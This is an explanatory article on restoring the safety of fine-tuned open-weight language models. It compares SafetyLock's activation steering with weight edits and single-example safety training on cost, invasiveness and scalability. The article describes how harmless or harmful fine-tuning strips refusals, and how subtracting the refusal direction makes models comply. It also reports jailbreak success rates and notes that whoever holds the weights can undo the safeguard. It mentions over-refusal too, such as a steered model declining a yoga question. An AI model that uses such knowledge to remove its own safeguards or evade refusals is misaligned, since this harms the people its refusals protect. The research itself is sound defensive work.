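# Restoring the safety of customised language models: activation-based fixes compared with safety training on cost, invasiveness and scalability

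## Why customised models lose their safety and how repairs are judged

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Companies and individuals customise models this way, for example to turn a general chat model into a medical assistant. As a side effect, the customised model often complies with harmful requests that the original refused.

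One way to restore a customised model's safety is to train it further on examples of safe behaviour. Another is to read or change the numbers the model computes while it processes a request, without retraining it. Supporters of these activation-based repairs argue that they cost less, disturb the model less and are easier to apply to many customised models. Judging that claim depends on how cost and disturbance are defined, and on safety tests that are less reliable than their precise scores suggest.

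### From pre-training to a customised model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This gives it language and general knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions or decline them. The developer then trains it on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example answers, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Other methods use comparisons between answers. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's preferences and then optimises the chat model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Any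 of this training is called safety training when its examples teach the model to decline harmful requests. The chat model, as its developer releases it, is called the *aligned base model*.

A third party that trains a copy on its own data ends up with a *fine-tuned version*. It can update every weight, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights and adds to selected weight matrices the product of two thin trainable ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains only 131,072. Either way, ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weight change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

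$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $s_i$ for the system prompt, $u_i$ for the user's message and $a_i$ for the desired answer. If the data contain no refusals, no term in this sum holds the model to the refusals it already had.

### How much safety gets lost

The founding result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

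Customers can weaken a model's safety even by fine-tuning it on harmless data. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar collection, did slightly less damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but did not pursue either explanation. When they added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, which was no better and still four times the original model's rate.

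Newer models have the same weakness, but to very different degrees. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on harmless data from up to five fields as part of *SafeTune*, a software library for testing repairs side by side. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on code lowered it by 64.5 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.3 in Qwen3-4B.

Publicly released fine-tuned models show smaller safety losses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that aligned model and found them 4.9 points less safe on average. One of the eight is the pre-trained model that Instruct was built from, which never had chat training. Excluding it reduces the gap to about 3.1 points. Another of the eight was 6.2 points safer than Instruct. In a family of Qwen models, the paper found no average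 loss of safety.

The same fine-tuning recipe can damage a model's safety by different amounts from one run to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 checkpoints from two small models, repeating every training run with five random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, and these varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the plain pre-trained versions, so the high absolute scores may not carry over to models that were aligned before fine-tuning. In *Harmfulness Remains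 Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started from aligned chat models and found comparable variation. Three seeds of the same recipe differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Safety can vary between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed, so if two repairs are each tested on a single, separate run, a five-point gap between them could be due to chance. Measuring the same fine-tuned model before and after a repair removes this source of variation, but doesn't show whether the repair would work as well on a model from another run.

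Fraser and colleagues also found that Llama lost far less of its safety when they trained it on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions instead of the answers in the datasets. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the new content or format of the data, and much less from the fine-tuning process itself.

### Refusal as a direction

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes a text. They depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same between requests. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat models, each token has a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. A *steering vector* is a fixed vector of the same length that an operator adds to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour in a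 chosen direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a vector for refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Their method, difference-in-means, runs the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones (128 of each), records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

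Suppose the stream had two entries instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts have states (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two harmless prompts have states (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The refusal direction is the difference between the means, **r** = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A state's position along this direction is its dot product with the unit vector, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 for the average harmful prompt and 1.2 for the average harmless one.

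Suppose fine-tuning shifts a harmful prompt to (3, 2). Its position is now 3.4, nearer the harmless side, and the model complies. Adding half of **r** moves it to (4.5, 4), position 5.9, back among the prompts that the model refuses. But a fixed vector is added to every request, harmless or not. Adding all of **r** to the average harmless prompt moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 4), the same point as the average harmful prompt.

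Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector to chat models' internal states made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga can be dangerous. Subtracting each state's component along the vector's direction made the models comply with harmful requests. A single vector may be too simple an explanation of refusal, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction but computes a separate direction for each set of test prompts. It presents its interventions as a check on whether each direction is relevant to refusal, and does not claim to prove that the direction causes it.

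Repairs of this kind need the fine-tuned model to retain some of the distinction between harmful and harmless content. Cao and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this: a readout fitted on the aligned base model still separated the two in all 138 fine-tuned models they examined.

### Four groups of repair

Researchers often sort defences by when they act. *Surgery* (2026), for example, separates methods that harden the aligned base model before customisation, methods that constrain the customisation itself, and methods that restore the customised model afterwards. Sorting repairs by what they change is more useful for weighing costs and side effects.

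| Group | What it changes | When it needs compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Weights, by gradient descent | During training |
| Weight edits without training | Weights, by a formula | Once, often for seconds |
| Activation interventions | Activations, while the model runs | Briefly in advance, then on every answer |
| Request filters | Nothing inside the model | On every request, for a separate classifier |

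Safety training can happen before, during or after customisation. The weight edits and activation interventions discussed here are *post-hoc*, meaning that they apply to a finished fine-tuned model and need no gradient training of it. These two groups overlap. Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting the refusal direction from the activations is mathematically equivalent to a certain change to the weights, and Han and Takahashi use a direction measured in activations to build a small weight update that an operator can attach or detach. A repair designed from activations can therefore work without any intervention at run time.

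### Cost, invasiveness and scalability

*Setup cost* is the compute that a repair needs once, in total or for each fine-tuned version. *Running cost* is the extra compute on every answer afterwards. For a provider with $N$ fine-tuned versions that give $Q$ answers between them, the total comes to

$$C = S + N\,s + Q\,r,$$

with $S$ for the shared setup, $s$ for the setup per version and $r$ for the running cost per answer. *Scalability* is the way this total grows with the number and the size of the models. A repair with a small $s$ suits a provider with thousands of versions, although a large $r$ can eat up the saving where traffic is heavy.

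Training can be quick at small scale. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3.35 billion parameters on a laptop in about 78 minutes. Using SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to protect refusals, took 88 minutes. Seth and colleagues patched the weights of a similar-sized model in 4.3 seconds. *Antibody* (2026) points out that hardening the aligned base model only has to be done once. However, a repair after fine-tuning gives the provider more control over what it releases, because defences at other stages may work only under particular training settings.

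A repair can be *invasive* by changing the model's weights or by changing its behaviour on ordinary requests, and it can do either without the other. Nikkumbh and colleagues added the refusal direction back into a fine-tuned model's activations without changing its weights. The share of Korean answers to harmful prompts that an automatic checker flagged fell from 21.2% to 1.2%, but the model now refused 25% of harmless requests. The 4.3-second patch, by contrast, changed the weights of a medical assistant and raised its refusals on one harmful test set from 57.5% to 72.0%, while its score on medical exam questions rose from 50.6% to 53.1%.

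In terms of changes to a model's weights, activation interventions are easy to reverse because an operator can switch them off, as Ostermann and colleagues stress. Critics such as Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, object that steering at run time tends to raise false refusals, needs careful tuning for each model and slows down deployment. They are promoting a rival method that edits the weights, so their objections need checking against measurements.

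### The tests and their judges

Most studies measure safety with lists of harmful requests. AdvBench is a common one, though many papers use only part of it. Chhabra and colleagues, for example, use the first 100 prompts. Qi and colleagues wrote another list, later named HEx-PHI, with 30 requests in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. The choice of list can change whether a model appears safe. In tests by Seth and colleagues, one model fine-tuned for medicine refused 79.5% of requests from HarmBench, another popular list, but only 22.1% of those from AdvBench.

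The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get past the model's refusals, so lower is safer. Studies define success differently. Chhabra and colleagues count every answer that a classifier does not label a refusal, while the headline rate of Qi and colleagues counts only answers with the top grade for harm. The definition matters because answers that are not refusals can vary widely in harm. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, one fine-tuned model asked for insults to use on a relative rambled about the economy, and another produced a list of abuse. Both answers counted as fulfilled requests, though a toxicity scorer gave them 0.04 and 0.90 out of 1.

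A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also measure false refusal and task accuracy. *False refusal* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest and part of OR-Bench measure it with safe questions that sound dangerous. *Task accuracy* shows whether the model can still perform its intended task, such as solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or answering medical exam questions (MedMCQA). One repair in the comparison by Seth and colleagues reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, which a safety score alone would not have shown.

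Researchers also have to judge the answers, and when there are thousands they usually use another model, called a *guard*. Nikkumbh and colleagues examined how far to trust one. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. Their guard, Qwen3Guard, flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers to harmful prompts and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one training run without knowing which model had written which. On that run, the share of answers judged harmful rose by 14.1 percentage points according to the guard, and by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points according to the three readers. One of the study's authors had read earlier samples, also without knowing which model wrote them, and detected no rise.

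Qwen3Guard seems to react partly to style. After the model was fine-tuned, the guard also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmless prompts, though these prompts look risky by design and nobody read the answers. Using a different guard would not have resolved this, because three other automatic judges matched human labels on 18, 20 and 22 of 30 Korean answers, compared with 24 for Qwen3Guard.

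Such biases in a judge can skew comparisons between repairs. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that mixing copies of the original model's own refusals into the training data left fewer flagged Korean answers than SafeGrad did, but led to more false refusals. They warn that part of this advantage may come from the guard's bias towards explicit refusal phrases, which the mixed-in examples teach. No person has read the answers from either repair.

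## SafetyLock, which adds safety directions to selected attention heads

SafetyLock is an early activation-based repair for providers with many customised models. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* as a "scalable, non-invasive solution" that restores a fine-tuned model's safety in under 0.01 seconds. They reasoned that retraining every fine-tuned model would be too expensive, because these models may outnumber the originals by tens of thousands to one. SafetyLock instead measures how the aligned base model's activations differ between safe and unsafe answers. It does this only once, then applies the result to every fine-tuned version.

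The paper dates from October 2024, and its models, Llama 3 and Mistral-Large-2, are long out of date. Other researchers have since tested its main assumption and measured the side effects of similar methods. The paper is still a useful starting point because it gives figures for cost, safety and side effects that readers can check against each other.

### Finding the heads and the directions

Every layer of a transformer contains an attention module, through which tokens exchange information. The module consists of *heads* that work in parallel. In Llama-3-8B each head computes 128 numbers per token, and an output matrix converts them into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of the residual stream. For layer $l$ with $H$ heads,

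$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l).$$

Here $P_l^h$ projects the stream $x_l$ into the head's smaller space, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The formula omits the layer's other module. SafetyLock adds its shift after $\mathrm{Att}$ and before $Q$.

SafetyLock takes most of its method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which shifted the outputs of selected heads to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. Zhu and colleagues replaced the true and false answers with safe and unsafe ones. One of their questions prompts the model to agree that a well-known rapper is an idiot. The safe answer declines to give an opinion, and the unsafe one agrees.

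The aligned base model processes these questions and answers while the software records the output $\mathbf{x}$ of every head. For each head, a logistic regression then learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}.$$

SafetyLock fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ of this small classifier, or *probe*, on 60% of the data and tests its accuracy on the remaining 40%. It then keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes, which means 24 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and 48 of the 5,120 in Llama-3-70B.

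The probes only serve to choose the heads. The direction for each chosen head is a difference between averages, taken over $N$ pairs of answers and the last $r$ tokens of each answer:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

This is the same subtraction that yields the refusal direction, except that it compares answers instead of prompts and is done separately for each head. Li and colleagues had found that the difference between averages steers better than the probe's weights. It raised their score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe weights raised it only to 34.8%. They used only the last token, whereas SafetyLock averages over several tokens, which is supposed to help the directions carry over to fine-tuned versions.

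The size of the shift depends on how much a head's output normally varies. Li and colleagues multiplied each direction by a strength setting $\alpha$ and by a single number, the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. SafetyLock instead computes a separate standard deviation for each coordinate, after multiplying the activations by the direction. Suppose a head has two coordinates, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The products then have standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha = 5$, the shift is 5 × (0.6 × 0.6, 0.4 × 0.8) = (1.8, 1.6). The direction is larger in the second coordinate, but the shift is larger in the first. The paper describes a shift along the safety direction, but its formula gives extra weight to coordinates where the direction is large or the activations vary a lot.

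### Why the directions might carry over

The 0.01-second repair depends on the aligned base model's directions still being right after fine-tuning. The paper's argument for this is short. Say that fine-tuning changes a head's average output by $\Delta_{\text{safe}}$ on safe answers and by $\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}$ on unsafe ones. The direction in the fine-tuned version is then

$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{\theta}} = \boldsymbol{\theta} + (\Delta_{\text{safe}}-\Delta_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

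If the two changes are about equal, they cancel and the old direction remains valid. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so the claim depends on measurement.

The published measurement covers only one head in Llama-3-8B, the 26th in the 31st layer, which had the most accurate probe. Safe and unsafe answers formed similar clusters there before and after fine-tuning on three kinds of data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, stayed below 0.00001 between the original and fine-tuned safety directions. Other heads and models may show less similarity. The assumption that safety directions survive fine-tuning is more plausible because the base-model readouts of Cao and colleagues still worked after fine-tuning. But even if the safety signal can still be read, adding a fixed vector along its direction may not restore refusals.

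### Two ways to apply the shift

In the *online* version, the software adds the shift while the model generates each token:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\sigma}_l^h\odot\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h\right).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\sigma}_l^h$ holds the standard deviations, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h$ is zero for heads that SafetyLock did not select. An operator can change $\alpha$ at any time, including to zero.

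The shift is the same for every text, and $Q$ is an ordinary matrix, so $Q(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{v}) = Q\mathbf{a}+Q\mathbf{v}$. The second part can therefore be computed once and stored in the model as a *bias*, a fixed vector that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. This gives the *offline* version, a one-time edit:

$$\mathrm{Bias}_l \leftarrow \mathrm{Bias}_l + \alpha\sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\boldsymbol{\sigma}_l^h\odot\boldsymbol{\theta}_l^h\right).$$

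The two versions differ slightly in practice because a stored bias also acts while the model reads the user's prompt, whereas the online method of Li and colleagues acts only on the tokens that the model generates. According to a note in likenneth's *honest_llama*, the code repository for their paper, results from the two are not directly comparable for this reason. The proposed fix is to apply the biases only after the prompt, but this would again require special software at run time. Zhu and colleagues offer both versions of SafetyLock but do not compare the versions' safety scores.

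They can also differ in speed. One package for Llama-2-7b-chat, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, applies the truthfulness shift online from a file of about 0.14 MB. Generation takes about 1.8 times as long as usual and uses hardly any extra memory. Most of the delay probably comes from the software that interrupts the model, because the arithmetic is only one extra vector addition per layer, as Li and colleagues point out. A better implementation could be much faster, but with the bias edit the model already runs at close to its normal speed.

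### Whether a bias edit is still non-invasive

The online version doesn't change the model's weights. The bias edit does change stored parameters, so it is literally invasive, but the change is very small. In Llama-3-8B the 24 heads lie in at most 24 layers, so the edit changes at most 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 of the model's 8 billion parameters. An operator who kept the vectors can undo the edit by subtracting them. The paper's claim of no intrusion is easiest to defend for the online version, and its claim of no extra computation at run time is easiest to defend for the bias edit.

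There is also a practical obstacle, because Llama models have no such bias terms. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, explains that developers leave them out because large models work well without them and omitting them slightly reduces the computation in each layer. In Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers the most common software for running open models, the setting for attention biases is off by default. According to Hugging Face, turning it on adds biases to the query, key and value projections, which prepare the inputs to attention, and to the output projection. SafetyLock needs only the output projection's bias, so whoever makes the edit has to turn the setting on, store the new vectors there and fill the other three biases with zeros.

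Providers can deploy the bias edit with common serving programs, although it slightly changes the model's architecture. The Llama code in vLLM, which many companies use to serve models, creates an output bias if the model's configuration specifies one. *llama : support attention bias on LLaMA architecture* added optional biases to llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers.

The online version needs software that can change activations during generation. Such software has become easier to find since 2024. IBM's steering toolkit includes a notebook, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, that demonstrates the head-level method, and the library by Seth and colleagues can run steering through vLLM as well as Hugging Face's software. Seth and colleagues leave steering out of their comparisons of weight-level repairs because it produces no repaired model file. SafetyLock's bias edit does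 produce one, but they don't list SafetyLock among their representative methods, so their results don't show how it ranks under the same conditions.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this reversibility is also a weakness, because anyone with access to the weights or activations could work out the shift and undo it. SafetyLock therefore suits a company that hosts customers' models on its own servers better than one that releases them for download.

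### The cost comparison with safety training

The paper compares SafetyLock with several kinds of safety training on Llama-3-8B. SFT and DPO both used 2,000 safety examples and were applied after fine-tuning was complete. DPO used the fine-tuned model's own answers, almost all harmful, as the rejected answers. The harmfulness score is the average grade GPT-4 gave each model's answers on HEx-PHI, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

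| Repair | Time per fine-tuned version | Extra GPU memory | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 0.01 seconds | 0 GB | 1.04 |
| SFT with safety data | 779 seconds | 38.32 GB | 1.03 |
| DPO | 7,622 seconds | 45.12 GB | 1.04 |

All three were about equally safe by this measure, since a difference of 0.01 in an average grade is too small to matter. On AdvBench, SafetyLock had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, at 0.19%. Its scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for the model fine-tuned on Alpaca, so the comparison seems to concern harmless customisation. In that setting, the unrepaired model had an average grade of 3.23 and an attack success rate of 42.88%. Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety reminder to the prompt, reduced these to 1.82 and 19.81%.

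The 0.01 seconds cover only applying finished directions to one more model. Extracting those directions from the aligned base model takes another 2 to 10 minutes. A provider with a single fine-tuned version therefore needs 120 to 600 seconds in total, compared with 779 for SFT, which makes SafetyLock 1.3 to 6.5 times as fast. The speedup approaches the factor of 77,900 implied by the table only when thousands of versions share one extraction.

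Choosing $K$ and the strength $\alpha$ takes further work, which the cost figures omit. For each candidate setting, the model has to answer a set of harmful prompts and a judge has to grade the answers. Both choices strongly affect safety. In one Llama-3-8B test, shifting six heads cut the harmfulness rate, the share of answers with the worst grade, from 70% to about 15%. Results were best at around 24 heads and slightly worse at 96. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 4 made both Llama models much safer, but higher values gradually made them more harmful again.

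The paper reports these trials on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, the same tests it uses for its main results. If the settings were chosen to do well on those prompts, the final scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. Li and colleagues were more careful. They chose their settings using about a tenth of their questions and scored their main results on questions they had not used to find the directions.

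SFT could also take less compute than it did in this comparison, because the compute depends on the number of examples. The comparison used 2,000, and researchers have since tried safety training with only one.

### Results by model and type of fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues damaged three aligned models by training them on three kinds of data, with five passes over the data in every case. The *explicitly harmful* data were rejected answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between pairs of answers. The *identity-shifting* data were ten examples written by Qi and colleagues, which contain no harmful requests but undermine the model's safeguards. The *harmless* data were 50,000 Alpaca examples.

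The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI and attack success rates on AdvBench, before and after SafetyLock. The AdvBench rates come from string matching, which counts an answer as a successful attack unless it contains a phrase from a list of stock refusals.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Explicitly harmful | 70.01% → 3.33% | 49.24% → 0.19% |
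| Llama-3-8B | Identity-shifting | 53.33% → 1.21% | 38.46% → 5.19% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | 54.24% → 0.03% | 42.88% → 0.19% |
| Llama-3-70B | Explicitly harmful | 45.76% → 3.64% | 44.81% → 3.33% |
| Llama-3-70B | Identity-shifting | 15.63% → 5.58% | 9.42% → 1.67% |
| Llama-3-70B | Harmless | 30.61% → 5.15% | 20.77% → 1.15% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | Explicitly harmful | 85.45% → 1.52% | 80.77% → 16.92% |
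| Mistral-Large-2 | Identity-shifting | 92.12% → 0% | 82.50% → 10.00% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | Harmless | 49.09% → 5.15% | 19.23% → 1.82% |

SafetyLock lowers every rate, most of them by a lot, and drops of 40 or 80 points on the same model are far too large to be due to chance. But the abstract describes a reduction from 60% to below 1% in models fine-tuned on toxic data, and most of these results are not that good. Only four of the 18 final rates are below 1%, and only one of those is for a model fine-tuned on explicitly harmful data. In a separate test with 10,000 harmful examples, SafetyLock reduced the attack success rate from 62.31% to 3.46%, still above 1%.

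One of the four, the 0.03% rate on HEx-PHI, also needs correcting. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.30%. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.3%, which would still be an excellent result.

Mistral-Large-2, the largest of the three models, did worst on AdvBench. After explicitly harmful fine-tuning and repair, it still failed to refuse about one request in six, although only 1.52% of its HEx-PHI answers received the worst grade. String matching could explain some of that gap, since a harmless or muddled answer without a refusal phrase counts against the model, but probably not all of it. The repaired model's average grade on HEx-PHI was 2.28, compared with 1.36 for Llama-3-8B and 1.16 for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4 must have given many of its answers intermediate grades, which the 1.52% excludes.

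SafetyLock also repaired Llama-3-70B less thoroughly after identity-shifting, leaving about a third of the worst answers. This model had lost the least safety, yet it ended up with a higher rate of these answers than Llama-3-8B, which had been damaged much more. The directions evidently work better in some models than in others, so providers still need to test each new model family, even after good results on another.

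SafetyLock did well against *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The paper combined four kinds with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B:

| Jailbreak | Unrepaired | With SafetyLock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 98% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 84% | 4% |
| GCG | 74% | 10% |
| PAIR | 70% | 14% |

The other defences in this test worked on the prompt or checked the answer. Only one, a filter for improbable text, beat SafetyLock on any jailbreak. It stopped every GCG attack, which relies on near-gibberish strings, but did nothing against the other three jailbreaks. All the rates in the test are even numbers, as they would be with 50 requests, so the 2% may be a single successful attack. The comparison leaves out safety training, so it doesn't show whether SFT or DPO would have resisted the same prompts.

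### Ordinary requests and other abilities

To check for side effects, Zhu and colleagues gave the models 500 everyday requests from Alpaca. The unrepaired model responded normally to 99.4% and the one with SafetyLock to 98.1%, a difference of six or seven requests, though the failure rate roughly tripled. Accuracy on AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction word problems, fell from 86.33% to 85.57%. Results on the other general tests, which included GSM8K and common-sense questions, were level with the original model's or slightly lower.

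The model-editing method in the comparison did far worse. It uses training to change a small region of the weights identified as linked to harmful answers. Afterwards the model responded normally to only 26.8% of the everyday requests, and its AddSub performance fell drastically. SafetyLock did less damage than this editor, but this is little evidence about other weight edits, some of which make much smaller changes.

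Everyday Alpaca requests are an easy test for false refusal because few of them sound dangerous. An overcautious model would mainly refuse harmless requests that do sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest. The 98.1% result therefore rules out a general breakdown, but it doesn't show whether a model with SafetyLock would answer a question such as how to kill a computer process.

The earlier work on truthfulness gives another reason for caution. Li and colleagues also called their method minimally invasive, mainly because it shifts only a few heads, but they measured its effect on ordinary web text as well. The shift changed LLaMA-7B's next-word predictions by a KL divergence of 0.40, and those of Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, by 1.41. Supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B towards the same goal, alternated with training on ordinary text to limit changes to the model, produced a divergence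 of only 0.01. However, the shift scored 43.5% for truthful and informative answers on LLaMA-7B, against 36.1% for fine-tuning. SafetyLock has a different aim and strength scale, so its divergence could be much lower.

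## Safety training with a single example

Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples for the safety training they compared with SafetyLock, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used only one in *Safety at One Shot*. Their example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a refusal that tells the user to follow security guidelines. They trained fine-tuned models on it ten times, which took one or two minutes of GPU time. Afterwards, the Llama models in the study almost never answered harmful requests and kept nearly all of their task performance. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

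Two other teams have since rerun the single-example method, and it worked less well for them. If one example is still usually enough, the compute required is a weak argument against safety training.

### Choosing the example

The candidates were 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, each with a refusal that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written. To choose among them, the method solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training: it starts from the fine-tuned version and finds the weights that result from a given selection of examples. The outer problem looks for the best selection. On harmful prompts, the repaired model should behave like the aligned base model, and on the customer's task it should behave like the fine-tuned version:

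$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}(\cdot|x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})}(\cdot|x)\big)+\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\mathbf{w})=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_i,y_i)}\big[-w_i\log \pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)\big],\ \text{starting from }\theta^*.$$

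Here $\theta_0$ is the weights of the aligned base model and $\theta^*$ is the weights of the fine-tuned version. $\pi$ is the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The list $\mathbf{w}$ has a 1 for each selected candidate and a 0 for every other. If the method can select only one candidate, the last term is constant, and the problem reduces to training on each candidate separately and keeping the one with the lowest total. Zhang and colleagues used a faster approximation.

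A provider may not need to repeat this search, because all the main experiments used the same example. But a poor choice of example can weaken the repair. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 95.2% after training on 100 harmful examples. Each of three refusals of very general requests, used alone, reduced this to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%.

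A single example can reduce attack success even if its answer is not a proper refusal. In one example from Anthropic's HH data, the assistant answers a request for "something bad" by claiming not to understand. Training on this example reduced attack success to 0% in both Llama models. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that a model has only learned to dodge questions.

### Why one example may be enough

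Training changes weights according to the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most quickly make the desired answer more probable. For a weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, and the share of its energy in the strongest $k$ is

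$$\text{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}.$$

If three directions have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, the first holds 9/11, or 82%, of the energy, because energy is proportional to the square of strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 directions held 92% of the energy of the safety gradient, although a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 directions. In the three other models, the top 20 held between 86% and 95%.

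Zhang and colleagues compared the directions from one example with those of the average gradient over the full safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.85 and 0.94 for the other models. One example therefore seems to change the weights in much the same direction as hundreds would. Editing the weights along the 20 strongest directions, without the ten rounds of training, also restored refusals.

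Some of this concentration would appear with any short text, whatever its subject, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. The overlap with the full set is better evidence, but it would be more convincing if compared with the same measurement for harmless examples.

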